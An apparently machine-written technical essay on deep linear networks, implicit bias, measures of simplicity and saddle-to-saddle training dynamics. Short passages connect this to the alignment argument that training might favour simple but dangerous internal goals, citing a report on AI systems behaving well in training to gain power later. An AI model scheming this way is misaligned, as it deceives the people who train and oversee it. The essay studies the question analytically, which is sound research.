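# Does depth alone make neural networks favour simple solutions? Deep linear networks and the argument that training selects simple goals

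## Deep linear networks and why they are studied

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, its weight matrix, and in most networks then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A deep linear network is a network with several layers and no nonlinear functions.

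A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another has the same effect as multiplying once by their product. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, observe that the deep linear network's loss differs from the ordinary linear model's only in having a product of matrices in place of a single matrix. Yet training the two on the same examples often leads to different results. Since both can express the same functions, depth must affect the result through the random weights from which training starts, the path training takes from there, or any penalty on large weights.

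### The network and its product matrix

A network with $N$ weight matrices maps an input $x$ to

$$f(x) = W_N W_{N-1} \cdots W_1\, x = Wx .$$

The number $N$ is the depth. The product matrix $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, which Cohen and Razin (2024) call the end-to-end matrix in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, determines everything the network computes. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and their size $k$ is the width. A very narrow hidden layer restricts what the network can compute. With $k = 1$, for example, every output is a multiple of the same quantity. Most of the theory avoids this restriction by making $k$ at least as large as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, so that $W$ can be any matrix of the right size.

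Infinitely many settings of the weights give the same product matrix. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

but one could just as well take the matrix on the left as the second layer and let the first layer do nothing. The two networks are the same function. They are different points in the space of weights, though, and training can move them differently.

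The usual training method is gradient descent. It computes how the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, changes with each weight, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Take the smallest possible case, a network with one input and one output that should learn to multiply by 4, with loss $\tfrac12 (w-4)^2$. A single weight at 0.01 has gradient −3.99, and with $\eta = 0.1$ one step takes it to 0.409. Now build the same function from two layers, $w = w_2 w_1$, with both weights at 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the old gradient multiplied by the other weight, or −0.399. One step takes each weight to about 0.14, and the product only to about 0.02. The data, the starting function and the step size were the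 same, and after one step the functions already differ. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this coupling dynamical feedback: the size of one layer sets the speed at which the other changes.

The second weight also changes the shape of the loss. With one weight, the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at 4. With two weights, it is zero wherever $w_1 w_2 = 4$, such as at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Halfway between those points, at (0, 0), the loss is 8 but the gradient is zero, so training that starts exactly there never moves. Cohen and Razin prove more generally that, unless the zero matrix already minimizes the loss, the loss of a linear network with two or more layers is non-convex, meaning it is not bowl-shaped.

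Theorists mostly work with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then follow a smooth curve, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. For the single weight above, starting from zero, the curve is $w(t) = 4(1 - e^{-t})$, which reaches about 2.53 at time 1. Such curves are easier to analyse than long sequences of discrete steps, and many results about them carry over to gradient descent with small steps. However, gradient flow omits the biases that come from finite steps and from the noise of training on random batches of examples, which Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

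### Rank and size

The measures needed to compare product matrices all come from the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The example matrix above sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is the same length. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1.

The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. In a matrix of rank 1 every row is a multiple of one row. Rank is a brittle measure, because a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 still has rank 2 although it is very nearly of rank 1. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, for this reason also track the effective rank, a smooth count that discounts very small singular values. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007, and *OpticalRec* (2026),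 a paper on recommendation systems, spells out the formula. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares $p_i$, and take

$$\mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75. Values of 3 and 0.01 give an effective rank of 1.02. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that the effective rank equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

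Norms measure the size of a matrix. The nuclear norm, or trace norm, is the sum of the singular values, which is 4 in the example. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example it is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. The nuclear norm is often used as a substitute for rank because computers can minimize it efficiently.

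### Matrix completion, the standard test problem

In matrix completion the task is to recover a table of numbers from some of its entries, for instance viewers' ratings of films that most of them have not seen. Suppose that the first row of a two-by-two table is 1, 2 and that the second row is 2, $x$, with $x$ missing. Any number fits what is known. Three of the possible answers look like this:

| Value of $x$ | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
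|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.94 | 4.12 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The Frobenius norm is lowest when the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm when it is 1, and the rank when it is 4, which makes the second row twice the first. The known entries don't determine which of these values is right, so the value a training procedure fills in shows the procedure's own bias.

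Gradient descent on a single matrix leaves the missing entry $x$ at its initial value, because the loss counts errors only on the known entries and its gradient with respect to $x$ is therefore zero. If the matrix is instead a product $W_2 W_1$, the weights that produce the missing entry also produce the known ones, so fitting the known entries changes $x$ too. Researchers call this approach matrix factorization, or deep matrix factorization when the product has more than two factors. It is the same as training a deep linear network, because the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the network's $i$-th output when the $j$-th input is 1 and all the others are 0. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set.

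In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora, Hu and colleagues ran the experiment that made depth look important. They generated random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and of rank 10, revealed a random subset of the entries, and trained factorizations of depth 2, 3 and 4, starting from weights close to zero. All hidden layers had width 100, so the architecture did not force a low rank. When many entries were known, all depths recovered the matrix well. When few were known, depths 3 and 4 recovered it markedly better than depth 2.

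Recovery is possible because a low-rank matrix has few degrees of freedom. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 5 has only 975 degrees of freedom, so a modest sample of entries can be enough for any method that favours low rank to recover the rest. The experiment therefore depends on the hidden matrix having low rank, which the experimenters ensured when they constructed it. If they had filled it with 10,000 unrelated random numbers, no preference of any kind could have recovered the missing ones.

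### Implicit bias

Such a leaning is called implicit bias, or in much of the literature "implicit regularization". It is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, with no penalty written into the loss. For a single linear layer with squared error, the bias is fully known. Vardi explains that gradient flow ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point, which is why $x$ did not change above. Implicit bias therefore does not require depth, though depth may change which solution is favoured.

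The idea arose from a puzzle about ordinary, nonlinear networks. These are usually overparameterized, with more weights than training examples, and textbook statistics predicts that such flexible models will fit the noise in their training data and fail on new data. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks of increasing size on images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The error on new images kept falling as more units were added, contrary to the textbook prediction, even though training included no penalty on large weights. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the optimization itself favoured solutions of low complexity, "for some notion of complexity, perhaps norm", and used matrix factorization as an analogy.

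In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones, kept the training settings the same, and found that the networks still fitted the labels perfectly. A network that can memorize random labels can also fit real data in ways that fail on new examples. If it usually does not, the reason cannot be that it is unable to represent such solutions, so something must be selecting among the fits.

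Researchers disagree about how much of this selection is due to gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe a growing view that much of it comes from the architecture, so that even weights drawn at random until they happen to fit the training data would often generalize well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that the phenomenon is special to neural networks; on his account, any flexible model with a soft preference for simpler solutions will behave this way. Arora and colleagues add that one must be able to describe the bias without looking at the test data, because "implicit regularization" would explain nothing if it only meant "whatever makes networks generalize". This is possible in linear networks, where the singular values of the product matrix can be computed.

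### What the linear model keeps and what it leaves out

Nobody deploys deep linear networks as products in 2026, but people still study them, in large part because they can be solved and still teach us something about real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which play the same role in physics. Deep linear networks are linear in their inputs but not in their weights. Because they are nonlinear in their weights, their training shows much of the behaviour seen in real networks, such as long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss, and a strong dependence of the outcome on the starting weights.

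Nam and colleagues also argue that linear networks can help diagnose what causes a phenomenon. If it appears in a linear network, nonlinear functions are not needed to produce it. Their best example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Researchers first attributed this to peculiarities of the arithmetic puzzles on which they had seen it. Later work traced it to a shift from training in which the weights barely move to training in which they change a great deal, and linear networks show both kinds.

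Recent papers also use the model to study the effects of depth itself. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) treats the last layers of a classifier as a deep linear network acting on freely adjustable features, and derives a bias toward low rank caused by the depth of that network. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies networks whose weight matrices are all diagonal, and finds that the bias of sharpness-aware minimization, a variant of gradient descent, depends on depth.

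A linear network cannot learn even "one or the other but not both". If its output is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), it has to be 2 for (1, 1), but the correct output is 0. The exact solutions usually also require gradient flow, carefully chosen starting weights and simplifying assumptions about the data. Results do not always transfer even between linear models. According to the review of earlier work in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), the greedy way in which matrix factorization builds up rank does not extend to diagonal networks, although these are a special case of matrix factorization. Vardi called the implications for nonlinear networks "still unclear".

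A linear network also has no goals, yet it is brought into debates about AI alignment to help answer a question about goals. Suppose that training produces a model with an internal goal, meaning an objective represented inside the model that guides its behaviour. The model might then behave well in training because it wants to help the user, because it wants to score well, or because good behaviour happens to serve some unrelated aim for the time being. If all of these goals explain the same training behaviour, the training data cannot determine which one the model has, just as the three known entries could not determine the fourth. The result may depend on a bias of the training procedure. Some authors argue that this bias favours simple goals, and that some simple goals are dangerous. The problem has the same form as matrix completion, but that similarity does not show which goals training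 favours. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) warn that researchers in learning theory already call a mathematical property such as low norm "simplicity" and then use the name in place of an argument that nobody has supplied. This mistake is even easier to make with goals, because there is no agreed counterpart of a singular value for comparing them.

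## What simple can mean, and four ways to favour it

A matrix can be simple because it has low rank, because its entries are small, or because a short program can write it out. These measures often agree, but a table with four entries is enough to separate them. Its diagonal entries are both 1 and the other two are missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, simulated training on tables of this kind, which every choice of $a$ and $b$ fits perfectly. Setting both to zero gives the identity matrix, which returns each input unchanged. Setting both to one gives the all-ones matrix, which makes each output the sum of the inputs.

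| $a$, $b$ | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (identity) | 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 1, 1 (all-ones) | 2, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10, 0.1 | 10.1, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The identity is the simplest completion by Frobenius norm, but the all-ones matrix is simpler by rank. Both have the same nuclear norm. For any two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is $\|W\|_F^2 + 2|\det W|$. For a completion with off-diagonal entries $a$ and $b$, this equals $4 + (a-b)^2$ when $ab \le 1$ and is greater than 4 otherwise. The nuclear norm therefore reaches its minimum of 2 whenever $a$ and $b$ are equal and lie in the range from −1 to 1. The identity is in the middle of that range and the all-ones matrix is at one end.

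Minimizing rank does not pick out a single completion either. The table has rank 1 whenever $ab = 1$, so there are infinitely many rank-one completions. For positive $a$, their single nonzero singular value is $a + 1/a$, which can be arbitrarily large. Choosing one completion requires a second criterion, such as smallest size, and even then the table with $a = b = -1$ ties with the all-ones matrix.

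Finding the lowest-rank completion is NP-hard in general, as *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes, so in practice people minimize the nuclear norm instead. This recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability once enough entries are known, but with only two of four entries known, it does not distinguish rank-1 from rank-2 completions.

### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s while working on induction, information and randomness respectively (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). As a measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity can differ from rank as sharply as the Frobenius norm does. The 100-by-100 identity matrix has the highest rank possible for its size,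 but one line of code produces it. A rank-one matrix of the same size built from random numbers needs a program that lists about 199 of them.

The length of a program depends on the language. The usual reply is the invariance theorem: for two universal languages $U$ and $V$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV},$$

where the constant $c_{UV}$ is the length of a program in $U$ that interprets $V$, and does not depend on $x$. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands, in a remark that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes. On that estimate the complexity of *War and Peace* is well enough defined.

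A two-by-two table of zeros and ones, however, holds only four bits. In NumPy, a numerical library for Python, `eye(2)` produces the identity and `ones((2,2))` the all-ones matrix, so the identity is shorter. A language with a one-letter command for "fill with ones" would reverse the order. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build one by adding a rule to an existing language that makes a very short program stand for the long program that writes the sequence. Such a language is contrived, but the theorem does not exclude it.

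Even if everyone agreed on the language, it would still be unclear what a short description shows. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines the argument that compressibility is an objective kind of simplicity which can justify preferring simple hypotheses. He concludes that this preference amounts to a specific assumption about the world, roughly that computation can capture the pattern in the data. His later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), relates this to a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, with which it succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. Preferences for low rank and for short programs are both assumptions of this sort, and neither follows from the other.

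### Simplicity of what a network computes

Arguments about the goals of AI systems mostly measure simplicity by description length, or something like it. Carlsmith (2023) complains that such discussions are often vague about which notion of simplicity they use, and he separates several. His report, *Scheming AIs*, examines whether AI systems will behave well in training in order to gain power later.

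Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program you would get by re-writing the algorithm that a network's weights implement in a language such as Python. Carlsmith attributes this notion to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It still depends on the choice of language, and Carlsmith is unsure when the constant would matter to an argument about goals.

Parameter simplicity is, roughly, how few of its own parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This definition avoids translating the algorithm into another language and refers to a resource that training actually has to allocate. But Carlsmith leaves open how to count parameters, and the choice matters even in the running example. In a two-layer network, the all-ones matrix needs one hidden unit, which adds the inputs and copies the sum to both outputs, while the identity needs two. The all-ones matrix is therefore simpler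 if we count hidden units. If we count nonzero weights, the two tie at four, because the all-ones matrix's hidden unit has two input weights and two output weights, and the identity is a product of two identity matrices with two nonzero weights each.

Carlsmith warns against a third notion, trivial simplicity, which treats "simpler" as just another way of saying "more probable". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call it simpler for that reason. But then "simple hypotheses are more probable" is true by definition. It is easy to make the same mistake with codes. Bédard gives the example of a race among eight horses, in which the favourite wins half the time and each of four outsiders wins one race in 64. The most economical way to transmit the results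 gives the favourite a codeword of one bit and each of these outsiders six bits, because the ideal length for an outcome of probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$. The favourite's description is short only because the horse is likely to win. Occam's razor, as Carlsmith uses the term, could be false, because it claims that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are more probable.

### Four claims about training

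Even once we choose a measure of simplicity, "training favours simple solutions" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Favouring simple solutions may mean that training learns simple parts first. Suppose that all four entries of a table are known and that its singular values are 3 and 1. A network might come close to the best rank-one approximation before it learns the rest. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) proves a result of this kind. It shows that, for a chosen rank $L$, there are explicit intervals of training time in which the product matrix is very close to the best rank-$L$ approximation of the target. One can test the claim by recording the singular values throughout training. The final table still has rank 2 because the data require it, so learning simple parts first does not by itself favour a simpler final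 solution. It can do so when some entries are missing. If the parts learned early already fit all the known entries, the error vanishes and training stops before the other parts have grown.

"Implicit bias" refers to the claim that, among the solutions that fit, training ends at a simple one. Testing this requires a loss without a penalty, training that continues until the error is practically zero, and a task with many exact solutions, where the candidate measures of simplicity favour different ones. When Arora and colleagues revealed many entries of a low-rank matrix, their networks ended near the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, but with that many entries this is usually also the solution with the lowest rank. The two differed only when fewer entries were revealed, and the networks then reached solutions with a lower effective rank but a larger nuclear norm. In the two-by-two table,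 the test is to train from many small random starting points and see where $a$ and $b$ end up.

Simple solutions may also cost less under a weight penalty. Practitioners often add a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the loss:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|^2 .$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, the loss can differ between solutions that fit equally well. With one layer, the weights are the entries of the table, so the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the identity and $4\lambda$ for the all-ones matrix. With two layers, the smallest possible penalty is the same for both, and with three or more it is smaller for the all-ones matrix. We can show this by calculating, for each table, the smallest sum of squares among the layers that produce it. Training is needed only to check whether gradient descent finds that minimum. Because the penalty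 is an explicit part of the loss, a preference that comes from it is not implicit bias.

Finally, simple functions may fill more of the space of random weights. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) defines $P(f)$ as the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. One can estimate it by drawing weights many times, without training, and counting how often each function appears. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports such counts from $10^8$ draws of ten-layer nonlinear networks, for functions from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, so draws made uniformly at random would almost never repeat one. The complexity measures included Lempel–Ziv complexity, which reflects how well a standard compression scheme shortens a function's list of outputs.

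Two things are easy to misread in such counts. A simple function can be more probable than any particular complex one although most draws are complex, because there are so many more complex functions. The 2023 paper found exactly this for networks with very large random weights. The theory also supplies only an upper bound,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-\alpha \tilde K(f) + \beta},$$

where $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the network but not on the function. Complex functions must then be improbable, but simple ones need not be probable, and *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that random deep networks are unlikely to generate some of them. Carlsmith suspects that a related bound, which uses true Kolmogorov complexity, is nearly empty, since knowledge of the weight distribution lets one write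 a short code for whatever that distribution makes probable. He finds the measurements more substantive, because Lempel–Ziv complexity does not depend on the network's odds.

Only the last of these four claims describes a prior in the strict sense, which is a probability distribution over functions that exists before any data. An order of learning describes the path training takes, and the choice among fits depends on the data, the starting point and the algorithm. The weight penalty is closer to a prior, because a statistician can read it as a bell-shaped prior on the weights. But minimizing the penalized loss finds a single setting of the weights and doesn't account for how many other settings compute the same function, whereas $P(f)$ adds up the probability of every setting that computes $f$.

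The difference has consequences. Under a strict prior, if two completions $A$ and $B$ fit the known entries equally well, the data cannot change the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Guess and Check draws random weights until a draw fits the training data to within a set tolerance. It follows this rule because each success is a sample from the prior restricted to weights that fit. Gradient descent need not follow it. Alexander and colleagues proved that in very wide linear networks, Guess and Check does no better than a method that ignores the data, in cases where gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix.

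Carlsmith finds a fifth route the most convincing. A simpler algorithm would free up parameters for other uses, and so earn more reward in training. Simplicity then matters because it improves performance, not as a tie-breaker between models that perform equally well. The two-by-two table provides no evidence about this route, because with enough width both completions fit perfectly and spare weights cannot improve the fit.

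### What "depth alone" has to mean

Adding a layer changes more than the number of layers, so a comparison between depths has to say what stays the same.

A comparison between depths should keep the set of available functions the same, as happens in linear networks with wide enough hidden layers. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) say in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that extra layers in these networks only re-weight the functions. In nonlinear networks, extra layers also enlarge the set, which could explain a difference between depths.

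The solutions being compared should also fit the training data equally well. Huh and colleagues trained nonlinear networks of various depths to reproduce linear functions, and the deep ones failed to fit the high-rank functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly. A deep network that ends with a low-rank solution and a large training error may simply have failed to learn, so we can speak of a preference only among solutions that fit.

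The starting point is harder to hold fixed, because one can match either the individual weights or their product. With one unit per layer and every weight at 0.1, the product is 0.01 for two layers and 0.0001 for four. If the weights stay the same size, the deeper network therefore starts much closer to zero. Keeping the product the same size requires larger weights in the deeper network. Alexander and colleagues keep the product the same size when they vary depth, rescaling the layers so that the product matrix always has norm 1. The choice can affect the answer because depth and starting size interact. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found that the preference for low rank depends much less on the size of the starting weights with three or more layers than with two.

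The natural baseline is a single layer. Gradient descent from zero leaves $a$ and $b$ at zero, so it returns the identity. With random weights, the layer favours low rank only as much as the distribution of the entries does. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) lists nonlinearity of the map from weights to functions as a condition for simplicity bias. That map is linear with one layer but nonlinear with two, because each entry of the table is then a sum of products of weights.

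Depth alone favours low rank if going from one layer to several moves the result from the identity towards the all-ones matrix while the data, the available functions, the quality of fit and a stated measure of starting size all stay the same. If this change happens only for some starting sizes, the cause is depth combined with a small starting size. The answer may also differ between gradient descent without a penalty, training with a penalty, and untrained random weights.

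## The order in which directions are learned

When every entry of a table is known, only one product matrix fits, but depth still changes the order in which a linear network learns it. A single layer moves towards the target in all directions at once, while several layers that start from small weights learn the strong directions first, and the weak ones stay near zero for a long time.

The parts in question come from the singular values. Any matrix is a sum

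$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top ,$$

in which each term takes the component of the input along a unit vector $v_r$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_r$ and sends it out along a unit vector $u_r$. "Direction" below means one such pair of vectors, and its strength is $\sigma_r$.

### Balanced layers

In the earlier example, a network with two weights should learn to multiply by 4. Under gradient flow, $w_1$ changes at the rate $w_2(4 - w_1w_2)$ and $w_2$ at the rate $w_1(4 - w_1w_2)$. Multiplying each weight by its rate of change gives the same number, so $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ always change equally fast and their difference stays constant. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) traces this to a symmetry in which doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the function unchanged.

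The same holds for matrices. For every pair of neighbouring layers, gradient flow keeps

$$W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} - W_j W_j^\top$$

constant. The layers are balanced if this difference is zero. Neighbouring layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of one layer are the input directions of the next. An input along $v_r$ therefore passes through the network without leaking into other directions. Each layer multiplies it by the same factor $a_r$, so $\sigma_r = a_r^N$.

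Random weights are never exactly balanced, but small ones are close, and Cohen and Razin point out that the imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Suppose two weights start at 0.1 and 0.05. The difference of their squares is 0.0075 and stays constant during training. When their product reaches 4, the weights are 2.001 and 1.999, although one started twice as large as the other.

### The growth law

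The pull of the loss $\ell$ on direction $r$ is $g_r = -u_r^\top \nabla\ell(W)\, v_r$, the rate at which the loss would fall if $\sigma_r$ increased. When the layers are balanced, we can derive in three short steps how fast $\sigma_r$ grows.

A change in one layer reaches the output only after the other $N-1$ layers have multiplied it, each by $a_r$. The gradient for that layer contains the same multiplication:

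$$\frac{da_r}{dt} = a_r^{N-1} g_r .$$

The strength of the whole network in this direction is $a_r^N$, and all $N$ layers change together, so

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N a_r^{N-1}\,\frac{da_r}{dt} = N a_r^{2N-2} g_r .$$

Replacing $a_r$ by $\sigma_r^{1/N}$ gives the law:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N\, \sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\, g_r .$$

The other layers enter the formula twice, once in the gradient and once when the change in a single layer becomes a change in the product. The vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ may turn during training, but this doesn't change the formula, because a vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself.

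Arora and colleagues proved the law in this general form, starting from an equation for the motion of the entire product matrix that *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* had derived a year earlier. Saxe and colleagues had already found the same power of the strength in 2013, for any depth, under narrower conditions: squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights aligned with the directions of the target. For two layers, they solved the equation completely. Each strength follows an S-shaped curve, with a rise time roughly inversely proportional to its final value. These curves matched well with a simulated network that learned the features of 32 items arranged in a family tree, even though it started from small random weights that were not aligned. The later version of the law drops the alignment condition and also covers matrix completion, where the pull on one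 direction can depend on how far the others have been learned.

Depth enters the law through the factor $N$ and the exponent. The factor speeds up every direction equally, so only the exponent can favour some directions over others. The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two, 4/3 for three and 3/2 for four, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. If the loss pulls equally hard on a direction of strength 1 and one of strength 0.01, the two grow at the same speed with one layer. The stronger grows 100 times as fast with two layers, 464 times as fast with three and 1,000 times as fast with four.

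With two layers and a constant pull, a strength grows exponentially. With three or more layers it grows faster than exponentially, so it stays near zero for longer and then rises more abruptly. Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they tracked the singular values of networks completing a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 entries, and again with 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens collection. At depths 2 and 3 the values grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, more sharply at depth 3.

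### A target with two strengths

Suppose that a target is fully known and has two directions, a strong one of strength 2 and a weak one of strength 1. If the network's directions already match the target's, squared error pulls on each direction in proportion to what is still missing:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = N s^{\,2-2/N}\,(\text{target} - s).$$

Both strengths start at 0.001 at every depth, so the factor in each layer starts at 0.001 for one layer, about 0.032 for two and 0.1 for three. Solving the equation gives the following.

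| Depth | Time when strong direction reaches 1 | Weak direction at that time | Effective rank at that time | Time when weak direction reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.043 | 1.19 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 0.0065 | 1.04 | 9.14 |

With one layer, the gradient along the strong direction is at first twice as large as along the weak one, but the strong direction also has twice as far to go. Both are therefore half learned at the same time, and the network's effective rank at that point already equals the target's. With more layers, the larger gradient gives the strong direction a small lead, which then makes it learn faster. At depth 3, the weak direction has hardly changed by the time the strong one is half learned.

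Part of this gap comes from the small start. If both directions start at the same very small strength $s_0$, the weak direction in a two-layer network is at about $\sqrt{2s_0}$ when the strong one reaches 1. It is at about $8s_0$ with three layers, $4s_0$ with four, and $2s_0$ in the limit of infinite depth. Two layers can therefore separate the directions as well as three if they start closer to zero. For example, starting at 0.00002 instead of 0.001 lowers the weak direction to about 0.006. One layer cannot do this from any small start, because the weak direction is always near 0.5 when the strong one reaches 1. So adding a second layer creates the order, and further layers make it less dependent on a tiny start.

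### Plateaus between ranks

The loss in this example, half the sum of the squared errors, starts at about 2.5. It falls to 0.5 when the network has learned only the strong direction and to zero when it has learned both. At depth 3, a plot of the loss would show two plateaus, each followed by a drop. During the first, which lasts until about time 3.9, both strengths are below 0.1. During the second, from about 5.1 to 7.9, the strong direction is within 5% of its target while the weak one is still below 0.1.

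Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some movements still lower the loss. One saddle is the network with all weights at zero. Another is the network that has learned the strong direction perfectly and has exactly zero strength in the weak one. Under the growth law, a strength of zero cannot grow when there are two or more layers, so a network at this saddle stays there. A network that only passes nearby has a little strength in the weak direction, which eventually grows enough to move the network away. Training in which the network passes from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising by one at each step, is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

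How much of this picture has been proved depends on the starting weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) study ordinary random starting weights as their scale approaches zero, without requiring them to be balanced or aligned. They prove that gradient flow leaves the saddle at zero along a path on which the network behaves as if each hidden layer had a single unit, then approaches a saddle of rank one. The proof assumes that one direction has a strictly larger initial pull than the rest. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers. For deeper networks, they prove only that the probability is at least one half, where they could not rule out that training gets stuck, though they expect that it does not.

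Jacot and colleagues conjecture the remaining steps, from rank one to rank two and so on. These are harder to prove because random starting weights guarantee that training leaves the first saddle in a typical way, but it might reach the next one from an untypical side. In networks with more than two layers, the loss also has a more complicated shape around the later saddles. In their simulation, a four-layer network of width 100 learned a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, and its loss showed three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. The conjecture concerns small starting weights, since they find no such sequence in wide networks with large ones. For networks that replace negative numbers with zero, the argument in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also requires large depth.

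The time training spends near the first saddle also depends on depth. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to that time in a two-layer network, but multiplies it by about ten in a three-layer network and by about a hundred in a four-layer network. Learning the directions clearly one after another requires small starting weights, so it can require long training.

*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) proves the whole sequence for two layers, provided that the starting weights are aligned with the target. Suppose each layer starts with strength $e^{-\delta}$ and time is measured in units of $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the S-shaped curves turn into steps, and a direction of strength $\sigma$ switches on at time $1/\sigma$. Between the $k$-th switch and the next, the network is the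 best solution of rank $k$. Each layer in the two-layer example above starts at about $e^{-3.45}$, so in the original time units the formula gives switches at 1.73 (3.45/2) and 3.45. The exact curves pass their halfway points at 1.90 and 3.45.

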